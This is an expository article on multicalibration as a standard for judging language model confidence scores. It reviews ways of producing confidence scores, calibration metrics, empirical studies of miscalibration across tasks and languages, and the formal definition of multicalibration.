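# Multicalibration as a standard for trusting language model confidence reports

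## What a confidence report is, and what calibration promises

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. Its answers to factual questions are often right and sometimes invented, but equally fluent either way. A confidence report gives an answer a confidence score between 0 and 1, offered as the probability that the answer is correct. Multicalibration is a standard for judging these scores, introduced by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues in 2018 in research on the fairness of algorithms. It requires, roughly, that the scores match how often the answers are correct within every one of a large collection of overlapping groups of cases. The older standard, calibration, requires this only across all the cases taken together. How much multicalibration adds depends on where the scores come from and how much calibration already guarantees.

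### Where the number comes from

The confidence score that takes the least extra computation combines the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in its answer as it wrote them. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, average the logarithms of these probabilities and exponentiate the result, so that a long answer does not score low merely because it is long. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, pointed out that token probabilities express uncertainty about wording, while a reader wants to know how uncertain the model is about the claim. For example, a model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris" or "It's Paris" (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*). The probability is split between the two phrasings even though they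 make the same claim. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter.

For free text, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) proposed an indirect way to measure confidence in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and take the probability of the token "True", which they call P(True). *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) also uses the name P(True), but for the share of "True" replies when the model is asked the true-or-false question several times.

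One can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses a prompt that presents the question and the model's full response, asks for a score from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("absolutely certain"), and then divides the score by 100. Any model that writes text can state its confidence this way, even if the vendor hides its token probabilities. However, the stated confidence is itself generated text and need not match the probabilities inside the model.

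Agreement among repeated samples can measure confidence without requiring the model to report its own. Nakkiran and colleagues put the same question to a model many times, use a second model to reduce each reply to a short standard form, and take the share of replies that give the most common answer as the confidence. This method requires generating many answers for each one delivered, and it assigns high confidence to a mistake that the model repeats every time.

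Finally, someone can train a separate predictor on labelled answers. Kadavath and colleagues did this with P(IK), for "I know", which estimates from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. It worked well on the kinds of task in its training data but was poorly calibrated on new ones. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a simple linear predictor using the model's internal activations performed well for little computation.

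These methods may not all measure the same underlying quantity. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five small models of the Qwen2.5 family and found poor agreement even among different formats for stating confidence. The models gave their confidence as an integer from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice between answering and passing, where a correct answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. The rank correlations between the formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, all below the 0.60 that the researchers had set in advance as the minimum for treating the formats as measures of the same thing. Of 15,000 integer replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher. Under that scoring rule, answering is better on average than passing whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds,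 yet the models passed in 26.8% of the cases where they had reported 90 or higher. Larger models may be more consistent, but the result is reason enough to ask which procedure produced any given confidence score.

The number a user sees may be the model's raw score or a score corrected afterwards, which is called post-processing. The simplest correction, histogram binning, needs calibration data, which are answers already labelled correct or wrong. It rounds the raw scores to a grid and replaces each grid value with the accuracy observed there. For example, if answers with a raw score of 0.9 are right 60% of the time, the corrected score is 0.6. Temperature scaling instead rescales all the scores with one fitted constant, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found it surprisingly often the most effective remedy for image and text classifiers. Neither method changes the answer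 or the model that wrote it.

A corrected score therefore reflects an outside check of the model's answers. Detommaso and colleagues say explicitly that their starting scores are heuristics without any guarantee, and that any guarantee comes from the post-processing. In the audit by Ghosh and colleagues, stated confidence has a low calibration error, but that result is for a corrected version of the five-label format, which never rose above 0.5 in nine of ten combinations of model and task. Good corrected scores are thus no evidence that a model describes its own uncertainty well. They also depend on the procedure that generated the raw scores, so changing the prompt can invalidate the correction.

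### Calibration, and two ways to measure it

A score is calibrated if, for every value *p* it takes, a fraction *p* of the answers with that score are correct. In symbols, P(correct | score = *p*) = *p*. The answers that share a score form a level set, and calibration constrains only the average accuracy of each level set, not the individual answers in it.

Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average absolute gap between score and accuracy across level sets, weighted by the size of each set. Real scores take so many values that most level sets would contain a single answer, so researchers sort the scores into bins and compare the average score with the accuracy in each bin. The result depends on the choice of bins. For one set of 842 answers, Ghosh and colleagues obtained an ECE of 0.050 for their internal predictor with 15 bins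 and 0.034 with 10. *V-ECE* (2026) adds that the binned estimate tends to overstate the true error.

Even without bins, a small change in scores can make ECE jump. A two-point example similar to one in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) shows this. Suppose that a model always gets one question right and another wrong, and that both answers have a score of 0.5. The ECE is zero. If the scores change to 0.51 for the right answer and 0.49 for the wrong one, they improve slightly, but each answer now forms its own level set and the ECE rises to 0.49.

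The Brier score avoids this. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, coded 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. In the two-point example it falls, as it should, from 0.25 to 0.24. It also splits into two informative parts. Take a level set with score *p* and accuracy *a*. A fraction *a* of its answers contribute (1 − *p*)² each, and the rest contribute *p*². Multiplying out gives

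*a*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *a*)*p*² = (*p* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*).

Averaged over all level sets, the first term on the right is the squared calibration error. The second is the variance that remains because right and wrong answers share the same score. Calibration removes the first term but does not change the second.

This is why calibration alone is so easy to achieve. If a model is right 60% of the time, attaching 0.6 to every answer gives a perfectly calibrated score, because there is only one level set and its accuracy is 60%. But that score cannot help anyone decide which answers to check. In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2014) makes the same point by comparing two calibrated weather forecasters. One announces a 50% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on half the days, and the other has a crystal ball and announces 0 or 1 without error.

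Measured scores can fall towards the useless end of that range. On the 842 answers mentioned above, of which 28% were correct, the corrected stated confidence was better calibrated than agreement among samples, with a squared calibration error of 0.0017 against 0.0081. But its Brier score was worse, at 0.171 against 0.147, because it stayed close to the average accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. Reporting 0.28 for every answer would have given no calibration error and a Brier score of about 0.202.

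Lin and colleagues included such a constant as a baseline when they trained GPT-3, a model from OpenAI, to state its confidence on arithmetic. They set the constant's value using addition and subtraction problems. On multiplication and division, its average calibration gap was 8.5 percentage points, and the trained model's was 19.0. On a different test, made of questions with several right answers, the constant's gap was 31.1 points and the trained model's was 16.4. The constant's gap grew because its value stayed the same while GPT-3 answered a larger share of the questions correctly. A score is calibrated for a particular population of questions, so a claim of calibration is incomplete unless it specifies that population.

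### Right on average, wrong in both halves

An average over a population can also hide differences between groups within it. Detommaso and colleagues contrast questions about US state capitals with requests for academic citations, where one would expect a model to do much worse. As an illustration, suppose that 1,000 answers all have a confidence score of 0.8.

| Kind of answer | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Score minus accuracy |
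|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 500 | 475 | 95% | −15 points |
| Academic citations | 500 | 325 | 65% | +15 points |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 0 |

The score is exactly calibrated over the pooled answers, with an ECE of zero, but it is off by 15 points for every kind of question in the pool. A researcher who uses the model only for citations will find that answers reported at 80% confidence are correct only 65% of the time, and no calibration test on the pooled answers would have detected this.

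The harm depends on the stakes of each error. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, observes that we can use calibrated predictions to work out how many events in a set will occur but not which ones, and that this is enough only when we care equally about each event. He proves that predictions calibrated on every set of events with the same stakes will correctly forecast the total gain or loss. In the table, the score implies 100 wrong capitals and 100 wrong citations, but the true figures are 25 and 175. If every error causes a loss of one unit, the forecast and actual losses are both 200 because the overestimate for capitals cancels the underestimate for citations. If a wrong citation causes a loss of ten units and a wrong capital one, the forecast loss is 1,100 and the actual loss is 1,775.

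Reporting 0.95 for the capitals and 0.65 for the citations would correct the miscalibration within each group. The reports would remain calibrated overall, and their Brier score would fall from 0.16 to 0.1375. The difference, 0.0225, is the square of the 15-point gap between the original confidence and each group's accuracy. When the two groups were pooled, that error was counted as part of the remaining variance, so it looked like unavoidable uncertainty.

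### Why not the probability of the single claim

Requiring the correct probability for each answer, rather than for groups of answers, faces two obstacles. The first is that this probability may not be a sensible quantity. For example, a given citation either exists or does not. Detommaso and colleagues note that once the question and the answer are fixed, the label may be fixed too. The probability of correctness is then 0 or 1, and a score that matched it would have to identify every right and wrong answer with certainty.

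Yang and colleagues distinguish the correctness of one particular response from the chance that the model will answer the question correctly when sampled again. If 70% of the samples are right, then 0.7 is a frequency that anyone can estimate by sampling and marking more answers. It is the right number for deciding how many times to sample the model. But they prove that the ideal score for a single finished answer is still 0 or 1.

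No record of outcomes could settle whether the single claim still has some probability between 0 and 1. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) describes a world in which every day has a one-half chance of rain, and another in which God picked the rainy days at random before time began, so that each day's probability is 0 or 1. The weather records would look the same in both worlds. Similarly, if 800 of 1,000 answers turn out to be right, the record can't show whether each answer had a 0.8 chance of being right or those 800 were true all along.

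The second obstacle is that even if the probability exists, data cannot determine it. A particular question and answer will usually appear at most once. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, considers methods that output an interval meant to contain the probability for a new case, and that must succeed at a set rate, say 90%, whatever distribution the data come from. She proves that when exact cases never repeat, such an interval must also contain the outcome itself, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. If the true probability is one half in every case, her bound implies that the interval's average length is at least 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, however much data is available. Popular questions do repeat, so text does not fit the theorem exactly, and assuming that similar cases have similar probabilities can give shorter intervals, but the guarantee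 then depends on that assumption.

The natural alternative is to look at groups of similar cases, but this raises what philosophers call the reference class problem. A citation in functional analysis can be grouped with other citations, with mathematical answers or with answers about obscure papers, and the model's accuracy may differ in each group. Adding detail does not settle which accuracy is the right one. Dawid gives the example of estimating a man's risk of death, where the matching cases dwindle as details are added, until only the man himself is left. Höltgen denies that this is a real problem, since one can choose a method that guarantees calibration on the groups one cares about. That is sound advice for a user with one purpose, but the maker of a general-purpose model has many users, most of whom it doesn't know, and the groups they care about overlap.

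We can measure averages over large groups, so they can prove a score wrong in a way that a single claim cannot. Dawid's 50% forecaster passes every test on the full record, but if wet and dry days alternate, checking only the odd days shows that he is wrong. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) extends this idea to prediction in general. Its goal is to make predictions that no test from a specified class can refute, rather than to recover nature's own probabilities. The 0.8 in the table fails once we separate citations from capitals, a test that needs only the question. A score that survived a million such tests would still not make any one answer certain, but it would be a far better guide than the average. How close such a guarantee can come to the single claim depends on the data, the computation and who chooses the tests.

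## How far language models' stated confidence matches their accuracy

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show the same kind of unevenness in real models as the illustrative figures for state capitals and academic citations. Some studies use the confidence that a model states as a number, while others use the probability that the model assigned to its answer token. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so results from the two are not interchangeable.

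### Hard and easy questions

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, measured stated confidence in eleven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Meta on six sets of questions. They preregistered the study, committing to their main analyses in advance. On multiple-choice questions, each model gave a probability for every option, and the probability of its favoured option counted as its confidence. Across all the sets, average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. Weighting the published results for each set by its number of questions gives lower figures, about 81% confidence and 72% accuracy, but the same nine-point gap.

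The size and direction of the gap depend on the questions. The table shows the eleven models' average results on five of the sets.

| Question set | Task | Average confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage | 82% | 94% | −12 points |
| SciQ | Science trivia | 91% | 96% | −5 points |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% | +10 points |
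| HaluEval | Judging a supplied answer | 69% | 52% | +17 points |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles | 84% | 59% | +25 points |

If a score were calibrated within one of these sets, its average there would equal the accuracy, so each gap is evidence of miscalibration. Correcting only the average would not help much. Lowering every score by nine points would remove the overall error but leave the models underconfident by 21 points on the reading passages and still overconfident by 16 on the logic puzzles.

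For HaluEval, unlike the other sets, the models rated supplied answers instead of answering the questions themselves. Each answer was presented as the model's own earlier one, and the model gave the probability that it was correct. About half of the answers were wrong by design, so the 52% is the share of supplied answers that were right. Average confidence in the supplied answers was 96% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 54% for OpenAI's o3.

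Psychologists documented the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. Both overconfidence and underconfidence can arise because confidence responds too little to difficulty. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 95% on an easy set to 35% on a hard one, while its stated confidence falls only from 85% to 70%. The model is then underconfident by 10 points on the easy set and overconfident by 35 on the hard one. Michael and colleagues favour this explanation for language models too.

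However, which questions are hard depends on the model. On the logic puzzles, four of the eleven models were right at least 95% of the time. The other seven were right on 29% to 45% of the puzzles and stated average confidences between 64% and 90%. One of the four accurate models, o3, was underconfident, with 82% confidence and 97% accuracy. Correcting stated confidence on these puzzles would therefore mean lowering it a lot for some models and raising it for o3. The sample is small because the researchers dropped every question that any model had failed to answer in a readable format, which left 86 of the original 230 puzzles.

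### LifeEval: questions with known probabilities

Reading passages and logic puzzles differ in more than difficulty, so comparing them cannot show that difficulty causes the change. Michael and colleagues therefore built LifeEval, a test that varies difficulty while keeping the task the same. Each prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the person's age at death and gives a probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

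Life tables from the US Social Security Administration supply the correct probability. They list *q*ᵢ, the chance that someone who reaches age *i* dies at that age. For a person who has already reached age *a*, the chance of living to age *i* is

*S*ᵢ = (1 − *q*ₐ)(1 − *q*ₐ₊₁) … (1 − *q*ᵢ₋₁).

The chance of dying at age *i* is then *S*ᵢ*q*ᵢ. If the model guesses age *k* with a margin of *r* years, the probability that the guess is right is the sum of *S*ᵢ*q*ᵢ over every age from *k* − *r* to *k* + *r*.

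LifeEval can compare a model's confidence with a true frequency on every question, without grouping answers first. It asks about an unnamed person of a given age and sex, so the relevant population is everyone of that sex who reached that age. Most factual questions have no such frequency.

With a margin of one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, but their guesses had a 9.6% chance of being right. With a margin of 20 years, their average stated confidence was 80.5%, and the chance of being right was 92.0%. The hard-easy effect therefore appears even when only the difficulty changes.

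The models differed much less in accuracy than in stated confidence. The best possible guesses would succeed 56.8% of the time on average, and ten of the eleven models succeeded between 53% and 55% of the time. The five models that their makers market as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, stated an average confidence of 53.5% for guesses that succeeded 54.2% of the time. For the six ordinary chat models, the figures were 66.5% and 52.8%. The reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037 and a correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and true probability, compared with 0.150 and 0.48 for the chat models.

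The overconfidence of Claude Haiku 3, a chat model, rose by almost exactly one point for every point of added difficulty, which is what would happen if its stated confidence did not respond to difficulty at all. Every confidence number it gave was a multiple of five. Across the chat models, 91% of the numbers were multiples of five, compared with 61% for the reasoning models.

Some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from having seen the life tables in training, but memorised tables cannot explain all of it. The researchers used another model to check the explanations given with the answers. It found clear use of specific table values in about 71% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of those from o3, and almost none from Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is also a reasoning model. On the 692 answers that showed no sign of the tables, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an ECE of 0.037, compared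 with 0.084 for GPT-4o, the best chat model on such answers.

The reasoning models' advantage is much smaller on other tasks. Their average ECE was 0.10 on true-or-false trivia, compared with 0.12 for the chat models, and 0.06 on science trivia, compared with 0.07. On HaluEval, a reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 4, had the worst ECE, at 0.45.

### Finding miscalibrated regions without naming them first

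These comparisons all start from categories the researchers chose. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, instead search for regions where a model is overconfident or underconfident without choosing categories first. They use answer-token probabilities, not stated confidence, and they test base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants.

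Their starting point is the residual, which is the outcome minus the confidence score. A wrong answer with a score of 0.8 has a residual of −0.8, and a correct one has 0.2. The quantity they want to know is the expected residual for each input *x*,

δ(*x*) = E[outcome − score | input = *x*].

The miscalibration field, δ(*x*), is negative where the model is overconfident and positive where it is underconfident. A single residual is a very noisy estimate of δ(*x*), because the outcome is either 0 or 1. Averaging over similar inputs reduces this noise, but requires a definition of "similar".

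The method learns that definition from data. A small neural network, φ, takes the language model's internal activations for a prompt and maps them to a point in a new space. The estimate for an input *x* is a weighted average of the residuals *e*ᵢ of the training examples *x*ᵢ,

δ̂(*x*) = Σ *K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ)*e*ᵢ / Σ *K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ), where *K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) = exp(−‖φ(*x*) − φ(*x*ᵢ)‖² / σ²).

The weight *K*, called a kernel, is close to 1 for nearby points and close to 0 for distant ones, and σ sets how quickly it falls.

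Training adjusts φ to maximize the average of δ̂(*x*)². If φ mixes questions about capitals with questions about citations, residuals averaging +0.15 and −0.15 cancel and the objective is zero. Separating them makes every local average 0.15 in size and raises the objective to 0.0225. But φ could also raise the objective by isolating each training example, so that the "average" is just that example's own noisy residual. To prevent this, training adds a penalty whenever the total weight of an example's neighbours falls below 20.

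Kobalczyk and van der Schaar first tried the method on artificial data, where they knew the true field. They gave three clusters of points different errors that nearly cancelled in the pooled calibration plot. The method had no information about the clusters, but its estimates on new points had a correlation of 0.95 with the true field.

They then applied it to twelve models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Ministral-3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Three of the four benchmarks used multiple-choice questions. MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro cover many academic subjects, and MedMCQA covers medicine. In the fourth, HH-RLHF, the model predicts which of two responses a human preferred. For each of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark, they marked the regions where the estimated field was below −0.05 or above 0.05. They then measured calibration error on held-out examples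 with a version of ECE that uses smoothing instead of bins.

In 18 of the 48 combinations, the error in the worse region exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06. The worse region held 41% of the test examples on average. The largest excess was about 0.13, for Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF, followed by 0.12 for Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU. The excess was 0.005 or less in another 13 combinations, including all three Qwen3 models and all three Gemma 3 models on MedMCQA.

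A search over many possible regions can find a bad one by chance, so the researchers reran the procedure on six combinations after shuffling the training and validation labels. The excess fell from 0.124 to 0.025 for Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU and from 0.084 to zero for Llama-3.2-1B on MedMCQA. For Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF it fell only from 0.135 to 0.063, so nearly half of the largest excess could arise without the hidden structure the method is meant to find. The remainder is substantial, and repeated runs with different random seeds produced similar fields, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.98.

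### Languages

Language is one category a user can see without searching. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared eight model families on a multiple-choice benchmark that human translators had translated into 14 languages besides English. The confidence score is again the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer.

| Model family | ECE in English | Average ECE in other languages |
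|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 0.046 | 0.231 |
| DeepSeek | 0.091 | 0.262 |
| Mistral | 0.239 | 0.342 |
| Phi | 0.205 | 0.271 |
| Aya | 0.207 | 0.268 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.158 | 0.212 |
| Qwen3 | 0.121 | 0.137 |
| Olmo3 | 0.287 | 0.272 |

Seven of the eight model families were better calibrated in English, but the direction of the error varied. Over all 15 languages, LLaMA3 was underconfident, with an average confidence of 36% and an accuracy of 43%. Aya, a family built for multilingual use, was overconfident, with an average confidence of 77% and an accuracy of 49%.

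The exact size of LLaMA3's gap is doubtful because the study's results for Chinese cannot all describe the same confidence scores. The study reports an ECE of 0.419, a Brier score of 0.196 and confidence scores that separate right from wrong answers no better than chance. An average gap of 0.419 adds at least 0.175 to the Brier score, which leaves about 0.02 for the remaining variance. With an accuracy of 23% and almost no separation, that variance should be close to 0.18. The general pattern does not depend on LLaMA3, since it also appears in most of the other families.

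Zhou and colleagues report results for stated confidence only from LLaMA3. Its ECE on open-ended factual questions was 0.269 in English and averaged 0.411 in other languages. On mathematics problems, the corresponding figures were 0.128 and 0.238.

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested 23 open models on the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Averaged over several ways of measuring confidence, the models' calibration was better in English than in any other language, although the lead over French was not statistically significant. The models also answered more questions correctly in English, but language was still associated with calibration after the researchers controlled for accuracy, so the hard-easy effect does not seem to be the whole explanation.

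Their study also compares the kinds of confidence. Answer-token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten samples, then verbal hedges such as "probably", which the researchers converted to numbers, and finally numerical stated confidence. Some models stated less than 25% confidence in their choice among four options, although blind guessing would be right 25% of the time.

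Michael and colleagues reached a different ranking. For the three models whose token probabilities they could analyse, stated confidence was usually slightly better calibrated than the token probabilities, probably because their prompts asked for reasoning before the answer. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the token "C" is almost certain to follow, whether or not the reasoning is sound. Terranova and colleagues measured token probabilities without any reasoning before the answer. Their ranking also changed on open-ended questions, where verbal hedges had an ECE of 0.490 and average token probability had 0.537, both very poor.

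Calibration also depends on training. In Terranova and colleagues' tests, instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, improved the calibration of stated confidence but worsened the calibration of token probabilities. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* that instruction tuning can raise confidence in low-resource languages with little or no gain in accuracy.

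### Harmless rewording

A confidence score would be hard to trust if it changed whenever someone rephrased the prompt without changing its meaning. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten ways of measuring confidence, including stated confidence, on eleven models. For each question, they tried several equivalent prompts, kept the answers that had the same meaning, and calculated the standard deviation of those answers' confidence scores. They then averaged the standard deviations over all questions.

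Most of the ten methods were robust to rewording of the prompt, and most gave similar scores to differently worded answers with the same meaning. These results are more encouraging than the poor agreement that Ghosh and colleagues found between formats for stating confidence. The two findings are compatible because replacing a 0–100 scale with five verbal labels or a choice to pass changes the task, while rewording a prompt does not. Still, the average change across questions can be small even if a few scores change a great deal, and wording chosen deliberately to change a score is a harder test.

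More seriously, many methods gave similar scores to answers with different meanings, even though two conflicting answers to a factual question can't normally both be right. Xia and colleagues used a simulation to show why calibration tests may miss this. They gave each of 100,000 questions a random difficulty between 0 and 1 and generated ten answers to each, so that an answer to a question of difficulty 0.3 was correct with probability 0.7. They used that probability as the confidence score for all ten answers, right or wrong. The score had an ECE of 0.01, and a correct answer outranked a wrong one 83% of the time. Yet the score did not depend on the content of the answers, so it could not help anyone choose between two answers to the same question.

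### Newer models

These studies do not cover the leading commercial models of late 2026. Michael and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and the models in Terranova and colleagues' November 2026 study have at most 32 billion parameters. The nine-point gap was measured on a particular set of older models, so it may not match the error of a current one.

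Trends with model size are also inconclusive. Terranova and colleagues found that calibration improved as models grew, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found that in several families the differences between regions also grew. Both can be true, because a model's average error can shrink while its remaining errors become more uneven. Together, these findings suggest that larger models may improve faster in some domains than in others.

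Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, argue that calibration metrics should become standard in benchmark reports. Readers could then track the calibration of new models as they appear. But a single expected calibration error (ECE) would be of limited use without separate results for different kinds of question.

### Would a list of groups be enough?

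The measurements give good reason to reject a guarantee that holds only on average. Developers could instead list the important groups, such as subjects and languages, and calibrate the score within each one. This would catch some of the errors described here, including the 25-point gap on logic puzzles, but the evidence does not show that it would catch most of them.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found that the regions where Qwen3-8B was overconfident or underconfident on MMLU-Pro each contained a mix of subjects. A score could therefore be right on average for physics but too high for some physics questions and too low for others. HH-RLHF's "helpful" and "harmless" labels did not reveal the hidden regions either.

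Obvious divisions can also be too coarse. Aya's calibration was worse outside English on average, but its ECE was better in Japanese (0.163) and Chinese (0.171) than in English (0.207), and worse in Korean (0.321). Calibrating it on "English" and "other languages" could leave errors in Japanese and Korean uncorrected. The score in Xia and colleagues' simulation is already correct on average for every question, so dividing questions into types, however finely, would not reveal its flaw. That would take a rule that also depends on the answer.

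A much larger collection of groups could include regions like those Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found. A program can check whether the estimated field is below −0.05 for a new prompt without knowing whether the answer is correct, so this rule defines a group as legitimately as "questions in Korean" does. Such rules are hard to find, however. These came from benchmarks with about 12,000 to 193,000 labelled examples, and each depends on the internal activations of one model. The researchers also have no proof that their search recovers the true field. It found almost no excess error in 13 of the 48 combinations, but the model may have been evenly calibrated in those cases or the search may have missed the regions where it was not.

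## What multicalibration requires

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed multicalibration to protect against discrimination that a check on group averages misses. The paper's predictions are about people, such as whether an applicant will repay a mortgage, but the definition applies almost unchanged to a language model's answers.

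### Which groups deserve a guarantee

Suppose members of a disadvantaged community repay their loans less often on average than other people. Telling these applicants apart adds little to a lender's returns, so an algorithm trained to maximise those returns may give all of them the community's average repayment rate as their score. That score is perfectly calibrated within the community, but it harms the applicants who were likely to repay.

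Multicalibration addresses discrimination that arises while an algorithm learns from data, but it does not fix problems in the data itself. If past discrimination has lowered a community's salaries, accurate predictions will reflect those lower salaries. If the only recorded attribute is membership of the community, no algorithm can pick out the members who are likely to repay a loan.

Checking calibration on a few large groups is too coarse, but checking it on every possible subset is too demanding. One of those subsets contains exactly the borrowers who will repay. A score calibrated on that subset and on everyone else would have to predict each person's outcome correctly, and a small sample of past outcomes doesn't contain enough information to do that.

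Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an auditor who waits for the outcomes and then points to a set of applicants who did better than predicted. The algorithm may have missed something about them, or they may have been lucky. They propose separating these cases by whether anyone could have picked out the set efficiently, in advance, from the available data. If so, the score should have been calibrated on it.

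Forecasts should be judged without hindsight. Suppose a forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city 20%, and it then rains on eight days in the first and two in the second. The first city's mayor could complain that her city's two dry days were given an 80% chance of rain, while the other city's eight dry days were given only 20%. But nobody could have told in advance which days would be dry, so the forecaster made no mistake.

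A group is computationally identifiable if a program within some fixed limit on size or running time can decide from the recorded data who belongs to it. The limit might allow any rule that combines four attributes, or any small decision tree. The groups can overlap, and their definitions need not involve race or sex. The limit excludes most random subsets of a large population, because describing one takes about as many bits as there are people.

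Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a score can meet this requirement however complicated the true probabilities are. If every group contains at least a fraction γ of the population, and a circuit of size *s* can check membership in each group, then some circuit of size proportional to *s*/(α⁴γ) computes a multicalibrated score, where α is the permitted error. Their proof constructs the score by repeatedly correcting it on groups where it fails.

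### The definition and its tolerance

Let *x* be a question together with its answer, let *y* be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let *f*(*x*) be the confidence score. A group is a function *g* that equals 1 for its members and 0 for everything else. The group calibration error is the average squared gap between score and accuracy over the level sets inside the group,

*C*(*f*, *g*) = Σₚ P(*f*(*x*) = *p* | *g*(*x*) = 1) · (*p* − P(*y* = 1 | *f*(*x*) = *p*, *g*(*x*) = 1))².

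The score is multicalibrated with tolerance α if every group *g* in the group class satisfies

*C*(*f*, *g*) ≤ α / P(*g*(*x*) = 1).

The denominator is the group's share of the data, so smaller groups have a looser limit. With α = 0.001, the limit allows a typical gap of about 3 percentage points over all answers and 10 points in a group that makes up a tenth of them. The limit is looser because accuracy is harder to measure in small groups. A group with a tenth of the data has a tenth of the labelled answers, so the squared sampling error in its measured accuracy is about ten times as large. The looser limit also makes the guarantee very weak for tiny groups.

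The score of 0.8 for both state capitals and academic citations fails this test. Its calibration error is 0.15², or 0.0225, in each group. Each group makes up half the data, so its weighted error is 0.01125, and the score is multicalibrated for these two groups only if α is at least 0.01125.

Detommaso and colleagues use this version for language models, as does *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026). Other papers use different definitions, so a value of α is hard to interpret without knowing which one applies. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) measures the ECE inside each group instead of the average squared gap. *MCGrad* (2025) describes definitions that apply the same limit to every group and a newer one that scales the limit with the square root of the group's share. Results often carry over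 from one version to another with a change in α. For example, an average squared gap of 0.01 implies an average absolute gap of at most 0.1.

The original definition is stricter about small groups. It requires the gap to be at most α in each level set of every group, whatever the group's size, after setting aside at most a fraction α of the group's members. Dwork and colleagues explain a problem with instead setting the limit for each level set to α divided by that level set's share of all the data. If someone assigned each case one of 100 scores at random, each level set would contain at most about 1% of the data. With α = 0.01, the permitted gap would be 1, so the random scores would pass. The squared version avoids this for large groups because it averages over the level sets before applying the limit. If half of all answers were correct, random scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 would have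 an average squared gap of about 0.083, far above 0.01.

### Calibration, multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Multiaccuracy is a weaker requirement than multicalibration: only the average score and average accuracy in each group have to match. Scores can be calibrated overall without being multiaccurate, as the capitals and citations example shows.

Multiaccuracy does not imply calibration either. Suppose every answer has a 50% chance of being correct, and a program gives each answer a score of 0 or 1 by tossing a coin. In any large group chosen without looking at the tosses, the average score and the accuracy will both be close to 50%. But the scores are not calibrated, because answers with a score of 1 are wrong half the time.

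A score can even satisfy both requirements and still fail multicalibration, as in this invented example.

| Kind of answer | Score | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Score minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.6 | 100 | 50 | 50% | +10 points |
| History | 0.8 | 100 | 90 | 90% | −10 points |
| Chemistry | 0.6 | 100 | 70 | 70% | −10 points |
| Chemistry | 0.8 | 100 | 70 | 70% | +10 points |

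Across both subjects, 60% of the answers scored 0.6 are correct and 80% of those scored 0.8 are correct, so the score is calibrated. Each subject has an average score of 0.7 and an accuracy of 70%, so the score is also multiaccurate. But a student who relies only on answers scored 0.8 will find 90% of them correct in history and 70% in chemistry, where the score carries no information about correctness. Multicalibration rules this out because it requires accuracy to match each score within each subject.

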